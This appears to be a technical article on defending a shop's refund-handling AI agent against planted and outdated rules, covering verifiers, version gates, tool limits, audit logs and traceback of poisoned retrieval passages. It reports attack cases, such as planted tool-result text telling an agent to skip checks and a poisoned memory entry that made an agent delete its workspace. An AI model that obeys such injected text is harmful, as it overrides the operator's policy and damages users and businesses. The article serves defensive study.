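| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
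|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| List of permitted tools, chosen by a model for each request | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted material | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Origin of each detail of the action checked separately | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The strict rule in the third row blocked more than half of the ordinary work. The rule in the fourth row lets the agent act after reading untrusted material, as long as the action's target came from the user or another trusted source. It stopped nearly as many attacks as the strict rule and allowed almost twice as many tasks.

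Neither rule handles a false returns period well. The shop's agent reads the rule store before every refund. If the shop labels the store untrusted, the strict rule blocks all refunds, and if it labels the store trusted, a planted page gets the same label. Checking the origin of each detail doesn't help, because the customer asked for the refund, the order is real, the money goes back to the card used for the purchase, and only the number of days is wrong. An outdated page passes for the same reasons, and it did come from a trusted source.

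Tracking origins is more useful when a planted rule arrives by email or from a website. If a refund depends on a passage from a customer's email, the shop could refer the decision to staff. When the agent saves text to memory, the label recording its origin has to last until a later session, and Dash and colleagues found no robust way to track this in current systems.

### A second model that reads the conversation

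Code can't easily tell whether a customer agreed to a charge or whether the agent offered insurance. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, June 2026) gives this job to a second language model, the verifier. Whenever the agent proposes a call that changes something, the verifier reads the conversation, the written policy and a checklist for that tool, which a model generated from the policy in advance. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

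On 50 simulated airline tasks, the verifier raised the share completed in all four attempts from 46% to 58% with GPT-5.4, from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, the share rose only to 50%. This suggests that a separate verifier helps more than having the agent recheck its own calls, though the comparison covers only one model.

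Kang and colleagues also planted text in the results of two lookup tools, falsely indicating that the agent could skip the normal checks. They used 24 tasks in which the policy required a refusal, with four attempts at each. A forbidden change reached the booking system in 11 of 96 trials without the verifier and in 2 of 96 with it. The verifier doesn't seem to have followed the planted text in either failure. In one it explicitly rejected the text, and in the other it misjudged whether the customer was eligible.

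The researchers describe this resistance as specific to the text they tried. They had told the verifier to believe tool results over customers' claims, but had not told it to distinguish the data in a result from any remarks included with it. An attacker's text can mislead a verifier that reads it, unlike code that compares dates. The verifier also received a fixed copy of the genuine policy, so the test did not measure how it would handle a rule planted in the policy itself.

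The verifier also made mistakes when there was no attacker. Its checklist listed three free bags for some passengers when the policy allowed four, and it left out a ban on changing cabin partway through a trip. One verifier rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes" because the customer hadn't replied with the single word "yes". Verification and the extra conversation after blocked actions added 13 to 45 seconds to the average task, depending on the model. Customers would probably accept that delay for a refund, but not for every question about opening hours.

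### When the check has the wrong rule

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based check for tool calls, warns that a wrong rule or missing exception still produces a wrong decision. If the shop cut its returns period to 30 days but left 60 in the check's table, the check permits the day-45 refund. If the shop later extends the period to 90 days but leaves 30 in the table, the check blocks refunds that customers are entitled to. An agent that reads the correct page can't correct either error, because the check makes the final decision.

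The table shows how different checks would handle the refund on day 45 when the correct period is 30 days.

| Source of the 60-day period | Code with the current limit | Data-flow rule | Second model with the approved policy | Second model searching the same store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page in the rule store | Blocks | Permits if the store counts as trusted | Should block | May repeat the error |
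| Outdated page | Blocks | Permits | Should block | May repeat the error |
| Invented by the agent's model | Blocks | Permits | Should block | Should block if it finds the current page |

The check in the last column offers little protection because the two models can make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose the agent acts on a wrong rule in 5% of cases and the check misses 5% of wrong actions. If the errors are independent, 0.25% of cases end in a wrong action. If both models rely on the same wrong page, the figure stays at 5%.

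Giving the check its own copy of the rules avoids this problem but creates another document that can go out of date. The shop could update both copies in one approval, but then a reviewer deceived by a planted page would put the false rule in both. It is safer for a second person to enter the new limit in the check's table, working from the original decision and not from the page. Software can then compare the two copies every night and alert staff if one gives 30 days and the other 60.

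Changing the check's rules can also break it. *VEPA* (2026) describes a system for updating such rules and identifies two dangers. A new rule may contradict an existing one, or it may overturn decisions that were previously correct. FORGE settles contradictions by blocking an action whenever any rule forbids it. An old permission left in place after a rule is tightened therefore does no harm, but an old prohibition left in place after a rule is relaxed keeps blocking customers, much as the consumer lender's old policy kept requiring extra verification.

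A check on tool calls also misses errors that involve no call. If an outdated page makes the agent too strict, it can refuse a customer's request without calling a tool. The shop can catch some of these cases by requiring the agent to make a tool call when it closes a request as refused, and checking that call too. The shop would need a different safeguard for what the agent says. Kang and colleagues note that their verifier checks a promise of a refund only if the agent also tries to pay it, and Air Canada had to pay damages over a statement alone.

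### A version gate and what it withheld

An approval can go out of date before the system carries out the action. *Approved Too Late* (2026) distinguishes between an approval that was correct when the system checked the action and one that is still valid when the action runs. If an agent prepares a refund on the evening of 28 February and the payment runs the next morning, the refund rule may have changed overnight.

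*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when permission changes while a team of agents is working. The change either allowed a previously forbidden action or forbade a previously allowed one. One group of agents acted on the policy they had read earlier. A second group reread the current policy before proposing an action. A third group also reread it, and a version gate then checked their proposals. The gate permitted an action only if the proposal had a valid link to the current version of the policy and to the records behind it.

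| Method | Wrong actions carried out | Authorised actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Use the policy read earlier | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Read the current policy again | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Read it again, then apply the version gate | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

Rereading the policy prevented all but one of the wrong actions. The gate stopped that one but also withheld 37 authorised actions. On these figures, the gate is worthwhile only if a wrong action costs more than 37 times as much as withholding an authorised one. At the hypothetical €4 per staff check used earlier, having staff review the 37 withheld refunds would cost €148. That is too much to prevent one mistaken refund on a €60 lamp, but reasonable for a €900 sofa.

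A version gate can't replace rereading the policy. In a separate test, agents submitted proposals based on the old policy. The gate stopped every wrong action, but none of the 120 authorised actions went ahead, even after the agents were told what was wrong and given one chance to correct it. An agent whose proposal fails the gate should therefore start again from the current policy.

These results depend on the agents having a reliable current policy to read. If the shop's old page is still in its rule store, an agent that checks again may get the same 60-day period. The agent needs a source limited to the version in force.

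### Which rules can be code and which need judgement

Kang and colleagues sorted the 43 rules in the simulated airline's policy by the information needed to check them. Only 14 can be checked from the tool call alone. Checking the other 29, including six of the seven on refunds and compensation, requires the conversation or the result of an earlier lookup.

Code could handle more than a third of the policy if it had access to the airline's records. Ten of the 29 need only a lookup, such as the customer's membership level or whether a flight has already departed. Checking those as well would bring the total to 24 of 43. The remaining 19 depend at least partly on what somebody said.

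The shop should check the returns period, the refund limit and the payment destination in code. It should also check for a manager's approval in code, as long as the approval is recorded in a system, not just stated in the chat. Deciding whether a lamp arrived faulty or the customer damaged it takes judgement. So does applying a rule that allows refunds "in exceptional circumstances", which the shop should probably leave to a person.

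Many rules combine the two. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) is a contract-review system, unrelated to Kang and colleagues' verifier despite the name. A language model answers narrow factual questions, and code applies the rule to the answers. This method was right on 93% of 475 decisions about confidentiality agreements, compared with 76% when the same model judged compliance directly. A system that never found a problem would have scored 86.5%, because most of the clauses were acceptable. The method also gave the same answer in all ten repeated runs for 97% of decisions. Similarly, in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), a model scores a proposed action against 27 rules, and code makes the final decision.

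For a broken lamp, the shop could have a model decide whether the customer describes a fault that was present on delivery, then have code apply the warranty period from the protected table. A planted page that gives a longer warranty can't change that period. The customer can still lie about the fault, so the model should be asked only about what the records can't settle. Similarly, the verifier in *PolicyGuide* (2026) accepts facts about eligibility only from tool results, but takes the customer's choices and consent from the customer's messages.

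### Limiting what the agent's tools can do

Limits on tools reduce the damage when both the agent and the check are wrong. The simplest limit is to withhold tools that the job doesn't need. In the AgentDojo tests, a list of permitted tools cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 3.1% and interfered much less with ordinary work than either data-flow rule did. But an agent that handles refunds needs the refund tool, so the shop also has to restrict how the agent can use it.

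A refund tool could accept only an order number, then look up the amount and the original payment card itself. A misled agent could still refund the wrong order, but it couldn't inflate the amount or send the money to a different card. An agent that only answers general questions doesn't need this tool.

Letting a model set the limits for each request is riskier. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, which does this, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%. Most of the remaining successful attacks occurred when the user asked to pay a bill without naming the account, so the limits couldn't specify who should receive the money. A fixed rule allowing payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before stopped every attempt to pay the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill to a new account.

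*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that restricting an agent's tools can't enforce a rule that depends on what happened in earlier steps. Permission to use the refund tool, for example, doesn't show that the agent first confirmed the lamp's return, so that needs a separate check.

Spending limits work better against a burst of fraudulent requests than against a slow error. Suppose the shop normally refunds 36 lamps a day at €60 each, or €2,160, and caps automatic refunds at €3,000 a day. An attacker who uses a planted rule to request 50 extra refunds can get at most 14 that day if the other customers also get theirs. An outdated page that adds four wrongful refunds a day brings the total to only €2,400. Over 30 days, those wrongful refunds would cost the shop €7,200 without the daily total reaching the cap.

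A limit tied to the rule covers both cases. The shop could send every refund after day 30 to staff, regardless of the agent's decision or the check's result. At the request rates used earlier, staff would get about four of these a day. They would also get requests from the February customers who are still entitled to 60 days, so the limit would delay some legitimate refunds. The shop has to review the limit whenever the returns period changes, or the limit will become outdated too.

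## Testing the system and tracing a wrong decision to its cause

An agent can break a rule even when its rule store is perfect, so a tester first needs to know how often that happens. τ-Banking, a fictional bank that Shi and colleagues built, gives a rough idea. On average, each of its 97 tasks requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 of the bank's 698 documents. The agent passes only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state, so a single missing or unrequested change counts as a failure.

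Scores have risen since March 2026, when the best was 25.5%, or 39.7% when the model was given the documents it needed. In a later update, Shi and colleagues reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5. On 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The test conditions differed, so the figures don't measure progress precisely, but the leading model still fails almost half the tasks. A single refund is much simpler than most of these tasks, so a shop's agent should do considerably better on it.

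Many of the failures look like policy bypasses. In one task, a customer falsely claims that the bank has approved all of their disputes, and many agents pay the credits without checking. In another, the customer asks to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, but many agents handle the requests in the order the customer made them. An auditor who saw only the resulting transactions could easily suspect a planted or outdated rule.

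### How ordinary errors hide attacks and drift

Suppose the shop's agent gets 10% of refund decisions wrong even with correct rules. At 40 requests a day, that is 120 wrong decisions in a 30-day month, and chance typically moves the total by about 10 either way. In a full count, another 50 wrongful refunds caused by an outdated page would stand out, but five caused by an attacker using a planted page would be lost in that normal variation. Even if the shop cut the ordinary error rate to 1%, or 12 wrong decisions a month, five more would be hard to notice.

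A full count also requires checking all 1,200 decisions. In a random sample of 50, staff should expect about five wrong decisions without the outdated page and about seven with it, a difference too small to prompt an investigation.

The shop can learn more by running the same requests twice, once with the agent searching the store and once with the correct rules supplied directly. Errors in the second run come from how the agent reads and applies rules. Any additional errors in the first run come from the search or the store. In the March tests, which used the same store for both models, Claude 4.5 Opus fell from 39.7% with the documents supplied to 24.7% with its best search method. GPT-5.2 fell from 32.7% to 25.5%, about half as many points.

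Repeating each request helps too. GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the τ-Banking tasks on the first attempt and 20.6% on all four attempts. If every task had the same 37.4% chance of success, the agent would complete only about 2% of them four times in a row, so it must succeed fairly consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. This consistency is useful to a tester. If a page changes and the agent then fails a case it normally gets right, that is good evidence that the page is at fault.

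### Typical questions and chosen questions

An outdated rule causes errors wherever customers' requests happen to fall, so the right test for drift is a random sample of real requests. Suppose the shop tests 300 of them and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which is 5% when p is about 0.01. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the average failure rate is below about 1%. For 1,200 requests a month, that still allows up to 12 wrong decisions.

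This test would almost certainly catch the outdated 60-day page. In the earlier example, the page causes about 4% of all requests to fail, so the chance of seeing no failure in 300 trials is about five in a million.

The same clean result doesn't measure how often the agent fails when an attacker chooses the question. Suppose a planted page affects refunds for only one model of lamp, which accounts for one request in 1,000, and the agent gets every one of those requests wrong. An attacker who buys that lamp succeeds every time, but the average failure rate is only 0.1%, and 300 random trials have a 74% chance of missing the problem.

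A test for planted rules has to start with the access a real attacker might have, such as the ability to send an email or edit a wiki page. The tester uses that access to look for the page and question that do the most damage. Running one such question 300 times bounds the failure rate for that question only. Any failure found shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but the tester may find none because the search wasn't good enough. Protection against every question has to come from a check that doesn't depend on the question, such as code that compares the purchase date with the returns period.

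The shop should repeat the drift test whenever it changes a rule, the search or the model. It should add cases on both sides of any changed limit and leave out labels such as "outdated" that would give the answer away. An attack test can become obsolete even if nothing at the shop has changed, because somebody has published a better attack.

### When a search score misleads

Testing only the search takes less work, since software can count how often the search ranks the right rule first. In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (June 2026) found that this count can be a poor guide to the decisions that follow. They trained a small language model to judge whether a simulated airline's agent should proceed, verify something first or refuse. They gave the model a short summary of each situation and one line of policy, and varied only the policy line. The scores below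 are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the three kinds of decision.

| Policy line supplied | Score |
|---|---|
| The correct rule | 0.60 |
| Whatever the search ranked first | 0.58 |
| A random wrong line | 0.32 |
| None | 0.21 |

The search ranked the exact rule first in only 7% of the 85 situations, yet the model did almost as well with the search results as with the correct rule. Someone who looked only at the 7% would have rejected the system, even though it worked about as well as it could.

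The evidence is limited. The situations came from only 15 tasks, and the true difference between the first two rows could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 in favour of the correct rule to 0.21 in favour of the search. Unlike a normal rule store, the lines available to the search also included facts about particular bookings. One person reviewed the 79 lines that didn't match the correct rule and found that 59 did not apply to the case. A model that decides correctly when given an inapplicable rule may be relying on other facts in the summary, and it could fail on a new case. In a separate comparison, a mismatched rule produced worse results than no rule.

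A search score can also overstate how well the system works. If the search returns both the 30-day page and the 60-day page, it gets full marks for finding the right rule, but the agent may still follow the wrong one. The shop should score the agent's final action and use search scores only to explain failures.

### What to record for each decision

After an agent makes a wrong decision, an investigator needs to know exactly what it read. Guda and colleagues, who described the consumer lender's outdated policy, found that the lender's original logs recorded the agents' tool calls but didn't link them to applicants. An auditor who started with a refused applicant therefore couldn't trace the refusal to the documents behind it. The developers fixed this by requiring a case identifier on every tool call, which meant changing and retesting every tool.

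For the refund on day 45, a useful record would contain the following.

| Item | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Refund request 1042 | Which searches, messages and payments belong together |
| Document identifier and version hash | Returns page, hash of the February text | Which version the agent read, and whether anyone approved it |
| Retrieval time | 24 April, 10:14 | Whether a newer version existed by then |
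| Exact text given to the model | The sentence giving 60 days | Whether the model had a rule that supported the refund |
| Action, and the facts behind it | €60 refund; purchase on 10 March | Whether the action broke the current rule |

The hash is useful only if the shop also keeps the text it was computed from. Otherwise an investigator can tell that the page has changed but not what it used to contain.

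A list of search results can't replace a record of the exact text the model received. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through agent memory, gives an example in which a search returned 12 harmless facts and the software then added seven past episodes linked to them. One of those episodes contained the planted text, so it reached the model without appearing in the search results.

The record should also cover what the agent writes to its memory. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker disguised a destructive command as a maintenance rule. The agent mistook it for a user preference and saved it, then retrieved it in a later session and deleted its own workspace. An auditor can trace the deletion to the memory, and the memory to the outside text it came from, only if the system recorded both sessions.

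Guda and colleagues number the events in each case so that a missing one leaves a visible gap, and they log each tool call before it runs. If the record is incomplete, the case goes to a person. They also assume that nobody can alter the log without being noticed, since an attacker who could edit it could remove the evidence.

The shop has to decide how long to keep these records. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for tracing drift, because an old page can stay in use for a year before anyone notices, and by then the logs of the earliest wrong decisions would be gone.

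### From the wrong action to its cause

Suppose an auditor comes across the lamp refund paid on day 45. With a complete record, six questions separate the likely causes:

1. What did the rule in force for this purchase allow? If the customer bought the lamp in February and was still entitled to 60 days, the refund was correct.
2. Did any text given to the model support the refund? If none did, go to question 6.
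3. Did someone with the authority to do so approve that text? If not, it is probably a planted rule.
4. Was it in force on the date that counts for this purchase? If not, it is an outdated rule.
5. Did its scope cover this customer? If not, the agent misapplied a genuine rule, such as the 60-day period for business customers. If it did, two valid rules conflict and someone has to decide which prevails.
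6. Did the model receive the 30-day rule? If so, the agent misread or ignored it. If not, the search failed and the agent invented a rule.

The auditor checks approval before dates because an attacker can put any date on a planted page. Even if the page's hash matches the approval record, a reviewer may have approved a forgery, so the auditor should also ask the person who supposedly made the decision. If the approval is missing, the cause may be an attack or a well-meaning employee who edited the page without permission.

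Even if the model received a 60-day page, something else may have caused the refund. For example, the model may have also received the correct page, applied it and miscounted the days. The auditor can test this by replaying the case with and without the 60-day page, on a copy of the system that can't move money. Each version needs several replays, because a single replay proves little when the agent makes ordinary errors. If the agent pays in nine of ten replays with the page and in one of ten without it, the page almost certainly caused the refund.

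Replays take a lot of computation when there are many suspect passages. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that removing retrieved memories one at a time requires a full replay for each. With ten passages and five repetitions of each test, that is 50 runs of the agent, plus five with nothing removed.

### Tracing planted passages automatically

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first system for finding the planted texts behind a wrong answer. The system, RAGForensics, starts with a question and a wrong answer reported by a user. It retrieves the top-k passages and asks a language model whether each one is meant to produce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the passages that are and searches again, because the next passages in the ranking may also be planted. It stops once it has k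 passages classified as harmless.

Against three attacks on three question collections, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later study by many of the same researchers, tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. It missed 54% to 87% of the planted texts on two collections, partly because instructions inside those texts misled the model judging them. After the researchers deleted everything it flagged, the attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time across five collections.

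Their replacement, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's opinion. It divides the ranked passages into groups of k and lets the system answer from each group in turn. It continues down the ranking until at least half of the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. Each passage u in those groups then gets a responsibility score,

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3.

ES is the similarity between the passage and the question. SC measures how well a language model can predict the question from the passage, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question. The system puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. It then splits the passages into two clusters by average score and treats those in the higher-scoring cluster as planted.

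RAGOrigin missed almost no planted texts in the main tests, and after they were removed, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. RAGOrigin also looks beyond the top-k passages. A version that examined only the top-k missed up to 80% of the planted texts, and those it missed could move up the ranking once the others were removed. Tracing one wrong answer took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

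These systems find the passage responsible for an answer, but they don't identify whether an attacker wrote it. The shop's outdated page is similar to the question and strongly supports the wrong answer, so it should score as high as a planted page. The higher-scoring cluster also always contains some passages, even if nobody has planted any.

RAGForensics also tests for errors that no attacker caused. It removes the flagged passages and runs the question again. If the wrong answer persists, it classifies the error as not caused by an attack. This can identify a rule that the model invented, but it would misclassify an outdated page as an attack, because removing that page also changes the answer. The shop should therefore use traceback to find the page and then check its approval and dates.

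An attacker may also alter only part of a page, such as one number on a genuine returns page. Deleting the page would also remove the exceptions and the refund procedure. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) tries to find the exact words responsible by masking a suspected phrase, leaving the surrounding text in place and asking the question again to see whether the wrong answer disappears. In tests with five kinds of attack and six language models, this method had the best balance, of those compared, between finding the planted words and not flagging too much other text. Restoring the last approved page is simpler if the rule store has version control, but knowing the exact words helps the shop search for them elsewhere.

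### Comparing the decision with the recorded policy

Traceback begins only after someone has noticed a wrong decision. Guda and colleagues describe a check that could find some wrong decisions without a complaint. It compares the factors that led to a decision, as shown in the case record, with those that the recorded policy version requires, and flags the case if they differ. The check is guaranteed to flag any injection that makes the outcome depart from that policy, provided that every tool call passes through the recorded path.

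The guarantee is conditional because an injection can also produce an outcome that agrees with the policy, and the paper excludes such cases. At the shop, the check would work as follows for a lamp bought on 10 March and refunded on 24 April.

| What went wrong | Period in the recorded policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the rule | 30 days | Flagged |
| An instruction in an email made the agent pay | 30 days | Flagged |
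| Planted text changed the recorded purchase date to 5 April | 30 days | Missed, since day 19 is within the limit |
| The agent followed the outdated page | 60 days | Missed |
| The agent followed a planted page that a reviewer had approved | 60 days | Missed |

The check misses the last two errors because it relies on the recorded policy being correct. It would have missed the lender's own error, in which the agents correctly applied a policy that the lender had already relaxed. Catching the outdated page and the false purchase date requires the same protected table and order records that an action check uses.

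The guarantee also depends on a complete and unaltered log. Guda and colleagues say it fails in practice mainly when tool calls bypass the recorded path. They give a proof but no measured detection rate. Because the check runs after the decision, it can help the shop find a wrongful refund but can't stop the payment.

### Recovering from a wrong rule

The shop should first make the wrong page unavailable to the agent, keeping a copy as evidence. At the same time, it should check that the correct page is in the knowledge base, or the agent may have no returns rule. If there is any doubt, the shop can send refund requests to staff until the repair is complete.

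The next step is to clear everything that software derived from the page, including graph descriptions, summaries and the agent's own notes. *MemoryDojo* traces a planted instruction that the agent Letta saved twice in its first session, in a memory block that the model always sees and in a searchable archive. The instruction was still at the top of the agent's memory before session 20, so cleaning only the archive would have changed nothing. The shop should also look for past decisions that the agent has saved as precedents, because a wrongful refund on day 45 can lead the agent to apply the 60-day rule again.

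Staff then rebuild the index, repeat the original request in several wordings, and check the exact text the model receives. Cui and Liu warn that a short planted phrase can still work after the system splits and indexes the documents again. If the cause was an attack, the shop also has to close the route the attacker used and inspect everything else from the same account. If it was drift, the shop has to find out why adding the new rule didn't withdraw the old one, since the same fault may have left other old rules in place.

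The last step is to review past decisions. Suppose the outdated returns page affected requests throughout April and May. The shop received 2,440 requests in that period, and the search returned the old page for half of them. Staff can find those 1,220 cases by searching the records for the page's hash. The two rules give different results only for requests made between day 31 and day 60, which make up 10% of these cases, so staff need to review 122. If the model followed the old page 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, about 98 of those decisions are wrong. Without the hash, staff would have to review all 244 requests made between day 31 and day 60, and they couldn't tell which errors the page had caused.

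If the page was planted, the search should go back to when it became retrievable, not just to the first suspicious refund. It should also cover other requests from the customers who benefited. An attacker may have tested the page on small purchases first.

If the old rule was too strict, the shop owes money to customers the agent wrongly refused. Some of them will have asked about a refund, heard that they were too late and never made a formal request. The payment records don't show these customers, so the shop can find them only if it has also kept the conversations.
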